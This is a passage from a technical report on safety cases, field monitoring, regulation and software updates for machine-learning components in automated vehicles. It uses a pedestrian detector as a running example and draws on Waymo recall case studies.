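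AMLAS, a method from the University of York, applies this to ML components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages with 17 activities. Each stage ends with a piece of argument, which the team builds by filling in a template. The templates use the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing claims, reasoning and evidence as connected boxes. Applied to the pedestrian detector, the stages look roughly like this:

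| Stage | Claim | Main evidence | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The ML component satisfies the safety requirements that the vehicle analysis allocated to it | The arguments from the later stages | A hazard that the vehicle analysis missed |
| 2. Safety requirements | A miss rate of 0.8%, with the other limits, is what the vehicle needs | The risk calculation and an expert review | Dangerous encounters occur more often than assumed |
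| 3. Data management | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Checks against the dataset specification | Nobody recorded wheelchair users |
| 4. Model learning | The chosen model meets the limits on internal test data | Training records and internal results | The team chose the model because it suited that test set |
| 5. Model verification | The model meets the limits on data its developers have never seen | Independent test results | The test encounters are easier than real ones |
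| 6. Deployment | The component still meets the limits in the car | Tests on the chip, on the track and with injected faults | The conversion changed which pedestrians it finds |

In its first stage, AMLAS assumes that the vehicle's safety process has identified the right requirements for the component, and everything else depends on this assumption. Hawkins and colleagues leave the proof to the safety case for the whole vehicle. This division is sensible when a supplier builds the detector and a carmaker builds the car, but the exposure estimate can go unchecked if each company believes the other has checked it.

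The allocation should also account for the rest of the system. Hawkins and colleagues let a team set less demanding requirements for the ML component where a non-ML component provides redundancy or a person can step in. The pedestrian detector's team can't rely much on the driver, since emergency braking activates only when the driver has not acted.

AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from labelled data before release and then stay fixed, as the pedestrian detector does. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) criticises AMLAS for relying on manual work and for covering too little about models that adapt after release. The paper also points out that good evidence for an ML component is expensive to produce, though this would be the case under any method.

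### A published example: SMIRK

Few companies publish their safety cases. The best open example for this report is SMIRK, a pedestrian braking demonstrator by Borg and colleagues. They applied all six AMLAS stages to its ML component and released both the software and the safety case. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and has a deliberately small ODD. When its radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision, a camera-based detector checks whether the object is a pedestrian. A separate monitor rejects images that don't resemble the training data.

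The hazard analysis found the same two hazards as for the running example, a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking". From these, Borg and colleagues derived requirements that a tester can check:

- The detector finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- It misses no more than 7% within 50 metres.
- It produces false detections in at most 0.1% of images.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian in no more than one image.
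- It places each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position.
- It processes at least 10 images per second.

Unlike the first requirement, the second prevents a detector from offsetting misses close to the car with detections far away.

The fourth is stricter than it looks. If a detector misses 7% of pedestrians in single images and the misses are independent, it misses at most one image in five in only 95.8% of sequences:

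0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ = 0.958

For 99% of sequences to pass, the miss rate per image has to fall to about 3.3%. If misses cluster, as they usually do, even fewer sequences pass. With complete correlation, a 7% miss rate means that 93% of sequences pass. An assessor should therefore ask to see the sequences if a report gives 93% detection and marks the sequence requirement as met.

Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an example in AMLAS and found that their detector could achieve it. They did not calculate it from an acceptable number of injuries, which is the weak point of these requirements. The safety case can therefore support the claim that the component meets its requirements in the simulator, but it cannot show that a car with such a component would be safe enough for public roads, where SMIRK was never meant to be used.

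All the training and test images are also synthetic. Borg and colleagues report that this particularly limits the negative examples, the images without a pedestrian. A simulated road has few of the posters, shadows and oddly shaped bins that cause false detections on real roads, so the evidence against ghost braking, where the car brakes for nothing, is weaker than the evidence against missed pedestrians. The detector is YOLOv5, which newer models have long since overtaken. Its 2022 scores are out of date, but the safety case's chain from hazard to requirement to evidence is still worth copying.

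### When a requirement is missed

When a test shows that the component misses a requirement, AMLAS sends the team back to an earlier stage.

Suppose the pedestrian detector meets its 0.8% limit overall but misses five of 150 children at night (3.3%), and the same limit applies to children. The team has several legitimate options. It can collect more images of children at night and retrain the detector, which then needs a new test set. It can add a second type of sensor. It can restrict the ODD to daylight, if the car can reliably recognise darkness and the driver knows about the restriction. Or it can repeat the risk calculation with better exposure data and show that the limit was wrong.

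The developer can't average the results for children into the overall result, or raise the limit to 4% just because the detector achieves 3.3%. An assessor can usually tell whether a requirement was corrected or relaxed for convenience by checking when it changed and whether the vehicle's risk calculation changed with it.

Some misses have a good explanation. If the detector fails mostly in the first few frames, while a person is only half in the picture, the car may still detect them in time. The team then has to prove this with results for whole encounters, which should be good if the explanation is correct.

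According to UL's guide, the SPICE release process requires a team to define criteria for each release and obtain approval against them before delivery. For the pedestrian detector, the criteria should include the limits for misses and unnecessary braking, the groups and conditions those limits apply to, and the number of unresolved doubts the carmaker will accept. A named person should sign for each doubt, because otherwise the release meeting tends to focus on the launch date.

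### UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0

AMLAS covers only the ML component. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a complete vehicle that drives without human supervision. It contains long lists of topics that the case must address or explain as irrelevant, including maintenance, sensor cleaning and the behaviour of other road users, but it sets no pass marks. It also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities with thresholds that show whether a claim still holds. The pedestrian detector is outside its scope because a driver supervises the car, but the lists are an easy way to find forgotten topics.

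Assurance 2.0, by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, changes the argument itself. Its main addition is the defeater, an explicit reason why a claim might be false. The team has to refute each defeater or record it as an accepted risk. The method also restricts arguments to five kinds of step, which Chen and colleagues describe and which fit the pedestrian detector easily:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The detector is good enough" becomes "it misses at most 0.8% of encounters".
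- Substitution replaces one claim with another, such as a claim about the deployed model with one about the trained model.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example day and night.
- Calculation derives a claim from numbers, as with three misses in 1,000 encounters.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim with a record, such as the test log.

Each step may need a side claim that justifies it. The substitution above holds only if converting the model to run on the car's chip doesn't change its results, but in measurements on converted classifiers, up to 4% of decisions changed. Decomposition needs a side claim that the parts cover the whole, which is false here because dusk belongs to neither part. A conventional diagram can show each step as only an arrow, which makes both problems easy to miss.

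Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the self-driving company Wayve, find that Assurance 2.0 lacks a standard way to check that a case is complete. Their template divides development into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, then examines each under six headings from factory quality control: man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. The headings should help teams remember what to consider, but they can't establish that a case is complete, because a team could work through "environment" without thinking of reflective clothing.

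### What approval authorities require

A safety case is about to become a legal requirement for automated driving systems in many countries. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules with the same content under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States. Regulation No. 185 covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and two classes of light vehicle (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

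Before approval, the manufacturer has to provide three main things: a safety management system, the results of the virtual, track and road tests, and a safety case to show that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. The safety management system is the company's organisation and procedures for safety over the whole life of the product, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes it as subject to audit. Monitoring and reporting continue after the sale.

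Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, contrasts the safety-case approach with a "bright-line performance metric". The safety-case approach is reasonable because no single metric could cover both a robotaxi and a motorway lorry, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever reads the case. A guidance document is meant to make those judgements more consistent. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that includes advice on evidence and is due for discussion in September 2026.

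Differences between authorities matter because of mutual recognition. In January, Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the powers of authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approved vehicle. The United Kingdom's delegate replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. A country may therefore have to rely on a safety case that another country's officials assessed.

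Neither set of rules binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026, and the text counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months. It can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News had expected this to happen a month after the June vote. An official of the responsible working party also gave January 2027 as the expected date, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

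The global technical regulation takes longer to have any effect. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member starts its own procedure to adopt all or part of it, and must give reasons if it cannot. China has announced more detailed national rules based on the draft. The FIA, a motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called for them to be seen as a beginning, "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

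The pedestrian detector needs none of this, because it assists a driver. Emergency braking in cars falls under an older rule, UN Regulation No. 152, which sets track tests with vehicle and pedestrian targets. A car must pass them to be approved, but a handful of runs in good conditions give very little evidence about a 0.8% miss rate.

Most duties in the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, do not apply directly to vehicles, because the Act lists the EU laws on vehicle approval and general vehicle safety in a section of Annex I that is exempt from them. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A carmaker with the records in the table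 above would already have most of what such rules could require.

AI that is not a safety component, such as a voice assistant, can fall directly under the Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The EU has since amended the Act through its Digital Omnibus on AI, so teams should check the amended text. The Omnibus has entered into force, according to a headline carried with ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

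### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She argues that hazard analysis works better because analysts start by asking how the system could kill someone.

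The strongest evidence comes from a British Nimrod patrol plane that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The plane's makers had completed a safety case for it the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the work had suffered from a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. About 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% were unclassified when the makers presented the safety case as finished. An independent adviser was involved but failed to stop them from doing so.

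One disaster can't show how often safety cases go wrong, and a team can be just as complacent with a checklist. But the mechanism is plausible, and machine learning offers it unusual opportunities. Suppose a detector's true miss rate is exactly at the limit, so that it has a 5% chance of passing any one test. A team that runs five separate tests and files only the best result has a 23% chance of a pass:

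1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

This can happen without anyone on the team lying. They only have to discount the four failures for reasons they would never have raised after a pass, such as a dirty lens, an odd dummy or a bad batch of labels.

Independent assessment is the usual remedy, but the Nimrod aircraft's safety case shows its limits. An assessor who sees only the finished argument, or whose contract depends on the project manager, adds little more than a signature. For the pedestrian detector, the assessor should have the raw test logs, including those from abandoned tests, and the authority to delay release. The team should also file each test plan with the assessor before the test begins.

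Explicit counter-arguments, or defeaters, are the other remedy. They make addressing doubts a required task, which is better than hoping for a sceptical reviewer, but there is still little evidence that they work. Chen and colleagues, who favour Assurance 2.0, list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among its remaining problems. A team can also fill a case with weak objections and refute every one, so the number of resolved defeaters is a poor metric.

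A better check is to plant flaws. Suppose a colleague hides ten in a copy of the safety case, such as a wrong dataset version or a missing condition. The reviewers find seven of them, along with 14 flaws that nobody planted. If they found the same 70% of the real flaws, the case contained about 20, and about six remain. Subtle flaws are probably harder to find, so six is likely too low.

Leveson's objection is therefore a good reason to change how teams write and review safety cases, but a weak reason to abandon them. Someone still has to decide whether the evidence justifies release, and without a written argument the assumptions behind that decision would be harder to find and challenge.

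### How to recognise a weak case

An assessor with little time can pick one serious hazard and follow it down to the raw data, then pick one failed test and ask what the team changed because of it. These two questions reveal a lot. Other warning signs are easy to look for:

- The main claim names no model version, ODD or limit, so no result could contradict it.
- Every test passed, and the list of known weaknesses is empty or contains only trivial ones.
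- A limit or a test plan has a later date than the results.
- The unit changes along the chain, from encounters to frames or from the worst group to the average.
- The checksum of the model in the test report differs from that of the model in the car.
- Several pieces of apparently separate evidence come from the same test set or the same simulator.
- The supplier's case assumes something that the carmaker's case also assumes, and neither has evidence for it.
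- Simulated mileage fills many pages, but the number of dangerous encounters is missing.
- Hazards are still open, with no name beside the decision to accept them.
- The team wrote the argument in the last weeks before release. Chen and colleagues cite the same complaint about GSN, which teams sometimes use to document decisions they have already made.

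## Monitoring vehicles in service and approving updates

The pedestrian detector's safety case contains estimates that no test before release could confirm, such as one dangerous encounter per 100,000 km. Once thousands of cars use the function, the manufacturer can compare these estimates with what happens on the road. The cars have to record the data needed for this comparison, and the team has to decide beforehand which results would count against the safety case.

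### What the cars should record

Engineers can't judge a braking event afterwards without knowing which model was running, what the camera saw and what the driver did. For the pedestrian detector, the log should cover at least the following:

| Record | Use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and checksum of the model | Links each event to the exact build | Two builds can have the same version label |
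| ODD state: speed, road type, light, weather | Gives error rates for each condition | The car may misjudge the weather when it matters most |
| Sensor health: dirt, misalignment, temperature | Separates faults from functional insufficiencies | A lens can pass the dirt check and still be too dirty for the detector |
| Confidence scores and alarms from runtime monitors | Reveals unfamiliar conditions early | A pedestrian whom the detector never finds has no score |
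| Disagreement between the camera and any radar | Reveals possible misses without a crash | Both sensors can miss the same person |
| Driver interventions and hard braking | Reveals possible misses and unnecessary braking | Drivers also brake hard for reasons unrelated to pedestrians |
| Near misses | Reveals danger that did not end in a collision | The car has to notice the pedestrian to record one |
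| Images and signals around each trigger | Lets engineers reconstruct the cause | The cause may lie before the recording starts |

Uncompressed full-HD video at 20 frames per second produces about 450 gigabytes an hour, far too much to send over a mobile network. A car can instead keep the latest seconds in a buffer and save them only when something triggers a recording. A clip from 10 seconds before the trigger to 5 seconds after it still takes up almost 2 gigabytes, so the car has to compress it. Compression can change what the detector finds in an image, so the car should also save the boxes and scores that the detector produced at the time.

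If the cars upload only clips triggered by events such as hard braking, the team won't learn about some of the detector's misses. Nothing triggers a recording when the detector misses a pedestrian who jumps back in time and the driver doesn't brake. The team also can't calculate a miss rate from the clips. If the cars upload 400 clips of hard braking in a month and 40 show a pedestrian the detector missed, the result could be very good or very bad, depending on how many pedestrians the cars met without a trigger. Counters of kilometres and detected pedestrians in each condition use very little data and supply part of the denominator for that rate.

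Random clips help with the rest, but only for ordinary situations. A fleet that covers 10 million km a month at an average of 30 km/h drives for about 20 million minutes and has about 100 dangerous encounters. If the team uploads 2,000 random minutes, the chance that they include any of those encounters is about 1%. The clips will show many pedestrians on pavements and crossings, which is enough for the team to notice if the detector becomes worse at finding people in general.

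Privacy law sets further limits, since images of recognisable people and records of where a car has been are personal data in the EU. Blurring faces before upload reduces the problem, but it can change the detector's response to the image, and it removes clues to age and skin tone that the team needs to compare groups. The manufacturer could have people label a small sample under strict access rules before blurring it and deleting the originals, but nobody could correct a wrong label after that.

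### Safety performance indicators

The pedestrian detector's team can borrow the safety performance indicators of UL 4600, each of which ties a threshold to a claim in the safety case. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions and injuries. Leading indicators count events or conditions that may precede harm. The pedestrian detector could have these, with illustrative thresholds:

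| Indicator | Type | Threshold | Claim it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful misses | Lagging | 1 per 10 million km | The vehicle meets its overall target |
| Unnecessary braking events | Leading | 1 per million km | The car seldom brakes without cause |
| Dangerous encounters | Leading | 1 per 100,000 km | The exposure estimate behind the 1% limit is right |
| Share of dangerous encounters at night | Leading | 50% | The test data resemble the road |
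| Dangerous encounters in which the system confirms the pedestrian less than 0.3 seconds before the car must brake | Leading | 5% | Detections arrive early enough |
| Cars whose model differs from the approved one | Leading | None | The cars run the model that the team tested |

The last column determines what the team does when a number crosses its threshold. If dangerous encounters prove twice as common as assumed, the limit on misses halves to 0.5%, although the detector has not become worse. Three misses in 1,000 in testing support an upper bound of about 0.8% on the miss rate, which is above the new limit, so the team would need new evidence or a better detector.

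Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a change in their number becomes visible sooner. They are useful only if they predict crashes, and the evidence for that is indirect. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission paper of October 2026 that tested indicators on SHRP2, a US collection of recorded everyday driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision reached 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Crashes can be expected to look different from normal driving, and these results do not show whether a fleet with more near misses one month will have more crashes the next. The SHRP2 data also come from human drivers rather than automated systems.

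A leading indicator can also improve for a bad reason. Drivers may intervene less often because the detector has improved or because they have stopped watching the road.

### When an alarm should sound

A fleet that drives 10 million km a month and brakes unnecessarily exactly once per million km will have 10 such events in an average month. The actual number varies by chance. If the events are independent, the probability of k events when the average is m is:

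P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With an average of 10, the probabilities for 18 or more events add up to about 1.4%. An alarm at 18 events would therefore sound wrongly in about one month in 70, but the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is much higher:

1 − (1 − 0.014)^12 ≈ 16%

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the team slower to notice a real problem:

| Alarm threshold | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Alarm in a given month if the rate is 50% too high | Alarm in a given month if the rate has doubled |
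|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 events | 4.9% | 45% | 43% | 84% |
| 18 events | 1.4% | 16% | 25% | 70% |
| 21 events | 0.16% | 1.9% | 8% | 44% |

A threshold of 16 or 18 is better than 21, because a false alarm takes a few engineers some days of work, whereas a doubled rate means ten extra braking events every month.

If the fleet normally has far fewer events than the limit allows, the team needs an additional alarm based on the fleet's own record. For example, if three events a month are usual, a new software version could triple the number to nine without reaching any threshold in the table. An alarm set at eight events would detect that increase, and at the usual rate it would go off by chance in only 1.2% of months.

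Fleet totals can also hide local problems. Suppose a tenth of the driving takes place in one city, where a new type of signpost raises the number of events from one a month to five. The fleet's total rises only from 10 to 14. At the city's usual rate, five or more events would occur by chance in 0.4% of months, so a separate alarm for that city would catch the problem. However, if the team sets such an alarm for each of ten cities of the same size, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 36%.

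All these figures assume that the events are independent and that every event reaches the manufacturer. One badly placed signpost on a commuter route can trigger several events in a morning, so the team should also count the separate locations where events happen. If a third of the cars lose their data connection, the number of reported events will fall by about a third while the danger stays the same, so the calculation should include only the kilometres driven by cars that were able to report.

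### Drift and harm

Traffic conditions change over time. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics* (Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri) distinguishes data drift, a gradual change in a model's inputs, from concept drift, a change in what the model is trying to predict. For the pedestrian detector, darker evenings in winter are data drift. Concept drift occurs if pedestrians learn that cars brake for them and step out more boldly, because someone who looks the same as before is then more likely to cross the car's path.

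One measure of data drift that Kemell and colleagues list is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which planner-based metrics also use. Here it compares the share of each condition in recent encounters with its share in the test data:

drift = Σ p_recent × ln(p_recent / p_test)

The result is zero if the shares are identical. Suppose 50% of the test encounters were at night, compared with 70% of real encounters in December. The drift is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. If the detector works equally well by day and at night, the miss rate stays the same despite this drift.

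Now suppose the share of pedestrians in reflective clothing rises from 0.5% to 2%. The drift is only 0.013, less than a sixth of the winter figure. But if the detector misses everyone dressed this way, the overall miss rate rises by 1.5 percentage points, which alone exceeds the 1% limit. The team would also struggle to notice the change. In a month with 100 dangerous encounters, about two would now involve reflective clothing, but even before the rise, 9% of such months would have had two or more by chance.

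A drift alarm is a reason to label some recent encounters and measure the detector's miss rate before deciding whether to retrain. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the detector still works, especially because the drift measure covers only conditions that the car records, and few cars would record what pedestrians are wearing.

### What manufacturers must report

Companies that put automated driving systems on the road have to share some of their field data with the authorities. In Regulation 2022/1426, the European Commission distinguishes in-service monitoring, the data a manufacturer collects as evidence of safety in the field, from in-service reporting, the data it passes on to demonstrate that safety. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers can't make that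 comparison from event counts alone, so they also need to record the distance driven and the conditions. They should take the reporting deadlines from the consolidated text dated 24 March 2026.

According to S&P Global, the UN rules of June 2026 also require on-board data recorders, as well as monitoring and reporting after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs describes draft guidance with templates for "reportable occurrences" and thresholds for critical ones. One reportable occurrence is a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when the situation calls for one. This is the UN term for a state like the EU's minimal risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering society SAE pointed out in April that this item does not require a report if the car reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place. A manufacturer that wants to learn from its fleet should record those stops anyway.

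The reporting rules are unsettled. In October the UK listed faults including a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence", missing rows in the templates and no recording of remote shutdowns. The European Commission proposed measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, a threshold for the change in speed during a collision, and leading safety performance indicators (GlobalAutoRegs summarises both papers). Until governments agree on such changes, two manufacturers could classify the same event differently, making their totals hard to compare.

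The European Commission proposed in May that manufacturers analyse every occurrence but decide case by case whether to take corrective action, GlobalAutoRegs reports. This is reasonable, provided manufacturers record their reasons when they take no action. Routine checks by authorities are further off. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the assessment of vehicles in use as still conceptual, and reports that an EU-funded project, CERTAIN, is designing a system for it.

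The United States has an older crash-reporting scheme, NHTSA's Standing General Order, now in its third amended version. It covers automated driving systems and level 2 assistance. According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a crash must be reported if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. For automated driving systems, a crash after which a vehicle needs towing also counts.

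According to NHTSA, companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly. The previous rules allowed one day for a first report on the most serious cases, as Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains. NHTSA has also added a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated driving systems. It no longer requires monthly reports from companies without crashes, so a missing report can now mean either that a company had no crashes to report or that it failed to report one. In older data, companies sometimes classified automated driving systems as level 2 assistance, or the reverse, and NHTSA is still working with them on corrections.

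None of these schemes covers the pedestrian detector by itself, but the carmaker must still recall cars with a safety defect, as Hyundai did over unexpected braking.

### Recalls that began with field data

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled its software in December 2025 because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The cars had slowed or stopped for the buses' flashing red lights or extended stop arms, then moved off too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the error to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. An older feature makes the cars avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car was in the school bus's way, and the car drove on.

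Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, soon after the release reached most of the fleet. In October its engineers analysed a rise in such events and found the cause. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its summary *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In the incident that concerned the agency, a car passed close to students getting off the bus, according to an NHTSA request for information. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then it knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

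The violations continued after the correction. The school district in Austin, Texas, knew of 20 incidents in that school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo completed the remedy, according to Coglianese (2026) in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

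Neither side's numbers show how well the correction worked. Citations depend on a camera or police officer recording the event, and few school buses are on the road in summer. A better measure would be violations per stopped school bus. If the updated cars had met 2,995 stopped buses without a violation, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%.

Closed motorway lanes caused a longer series of problems in 2026. The table combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later reports by Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*:

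| Date in 2026 | Field data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix | Motorway restrictions until operational changes were ready |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks near San Francisco | New motorway restrictions; software update from 16 June; return to motorways from 25 June |
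| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes | Update on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more entries | End of all motorway trips; recall of 4,488 vehicles |

The April and May events had partly different causes. In April the cars did not recognise the closure signs, while in May the software sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Fixing one cause may not fix another, so testing the updated cars only on copies of the original events would have been too narrow. Waymo's recall report does not include the number of closed lanes that the updated cars handled correctly before they returned to motorways.

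Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the events of October and November, yet California's regulator called them an "imminent hazard" and barred the cars from motorways. The regulator was right not to wait for collisions or injuries, which are lagging indicators, because people work on foot in those lanes.

A single event led to another recall. On 20 April an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, slowed down and kept going. That day the company began excluding roads and times with a high flood risk, and four days later it decided on a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Narrowing the operating conditions is the fastest remedy because it requires no retraining. Waymo could do it at once because it owns every car. The maker of the pedestrian detector can switch the function off in certain conditions, but its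 customers will still drive in those conditions.

### Retraining and regression tests

Suppose the pedestrian detector confirms pedestrians late more often two years after release, and the team decides to retrain it. The engineers reproduce the failures from recorded clips, collect and label similar encounters, and train a new model on the enlarged dataset. They have to keep some of the new encounters out of training for testing.

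A regression test then checks whether the change has broken anything that worked before. The team assembles 1,000 new test encounters that match current roads and runs both models on them. The old model missed three of 1,000 before release, but it misses 10 of these. The new model misses eight:

| | New model detects | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model detects | 985 | 5 |
| Old model misses | 7 | 3 |

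The average has improved, but the new model misses five pedestrians whom the old one detected. The negative flip rate is therefore 5 out of 1,000 test encounters, or 0.5%. The improvement could easily be luck. The models differ on 12 encounters, and the new one detected the pedestrian in seven of them. A fair coin tossed 12 times has a 39% chance of landing heads at least seven times.

The new model also fails the target. With eight misses in 1,000, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1.4%, which exceeds both the 1% limit for the whole chain and the stricter 0.8% limit for the ML component. To support even the 1% limit, it could have missed at most four.

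Rejecting the update leaves the old model on the road, and its upper bound is even higher, at 1.7%. That would be a strong argument for approving the update if the new model were clearly better, but the difference is small, so the team should first look at the five new misses. If all five are children at dusk, the update would shift the danger to a group that detectors already miss too often. If they have nothing in common and the old model's scores on them were barely above the threshold, they probably reflect the random variation of any retraining. Whatever the team finds, the old model's 10 misses contradict a claim in the safety case, so the carmaker also has to decide what to tell current drivers.

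Regression tests have to cover the whole vehicle. In the school-bus case, an old feature misbehaved when only the predictions it received had changed. A new pedestrian detector could find just as many people but more often lose them for a frame or two, which would delay the persistence check. End-to-end systems make this work harder. In a paper on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan lists poor reproducibility and difficult root-cause analysis among the concerns about them, so engineers may not know which cause to correct.

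### Rolling out the new version

Before the new model controls the brakes, it can run in the background in customers' cars while the old one keeps control. The cars record when the two models' outputs differ. This tests the new model on real streets without letting it affect the braking, but the chip needs enough spare computing capacity to run both models, and the test can't show what would happen after the new model started braking.

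The manufacturer then activates the new version in a small part of the fleet. How much this reveals depends on the distance driven:

| Share of the fleet | Distance in a month | Unnecessary braking events expected at the limit | Rate that a month without events rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 km | 0.1 | 30 per million km |
| 10% | 1 million km | 1 | 3 per million km |
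| 30% | 3 million km | 3 | 1 per million km |
| 100% | 10 million km | 10 | 0.3 per million km |

The 1% stage can reveal only gross faults. A version that brakes without cause ten times as often as permitted still has a 37% chance of getting through that month without an event. To check for missed pedestrians, even the whole fleet would need three months to encounter 299 people in real danger. So although a partial rollout limits the number of people exposed to a bad update, it can't replace the tests before release.

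The manufacturer should choose the first cars to receive an update at random, because cars belonging to employees or volunteers may all be driven in one region. It should also decide in advance which results will stop the rollout, and compare the updated cars with cars on the old version in the same weeks, so that problems caused by bad weather aren't blamed on the update.

### Approval under UN Regulation No. 156

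In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates, a manufacturer needs a certified software update management system. This is a set of procedures for identifying every software version, checking whether an update affects an approved function, documenting the change and protecting the update from tampering. If an installation fails, the car must be able to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state.

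The regulation sets no limit for missed pedestrians. If the new model affects the approval for emergency braking, the manufacturer must return to the approval authority, which decides whether to extend the existing approval under Regulation No. 152 or require new tests. The old and new models would probably both pass the few track tests in Regulation No. 152, so the manufacturer's own regression tests are the more demanding check.

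Authorities track approved software by an identification number. The European Commission's version for automated driving identifies the software that is relevant to the approval. Under Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer has to change the number only if a modification leads to an extended or new approval. Two models with different weights can therefore share a number, so an investigator also needs the model's checksum to determine which one failed to detect a pedestrian.

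Approval is more complicated when a supplier owns the model. In October 2026 the UK examined whether authorities could approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, as they already do with lights and tyres. The difficulties it listed included unclear legal responsibility and the risk that information might be withheld, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Even without separate approval, the supplier of a pedestrian detector faces a similar problem, because the carmaker receives the field data but the supplier retrains the model. Their contract should specify who gets clips from that data, how quickly, and who can stop a rollout.

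## Comparing crash rates with human driving

A manufacturer's own indicators show whether its fleet is getting better or worse, but not whether it is safer than human drivers. To find that out, analysts compare the fleet's crashes per mile with the human rate on similar roads. The comparison uses the number of crashes and the distance driven for each group, and analysts who choose these figures differently can reach very different results.

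### Choosing the outcome and the benchmark

The type of crash being compared must be recorded in roughly the same way for driverless cars and human drivers, so the comparison can't include every contact. Until mid-2025, US operators of driverless cars had to report even scrapes. In 41% of the vehicle crashes that Waymo has reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph (1.6 km/h). People seldom report such crashes to the police, and NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers also go unreported.

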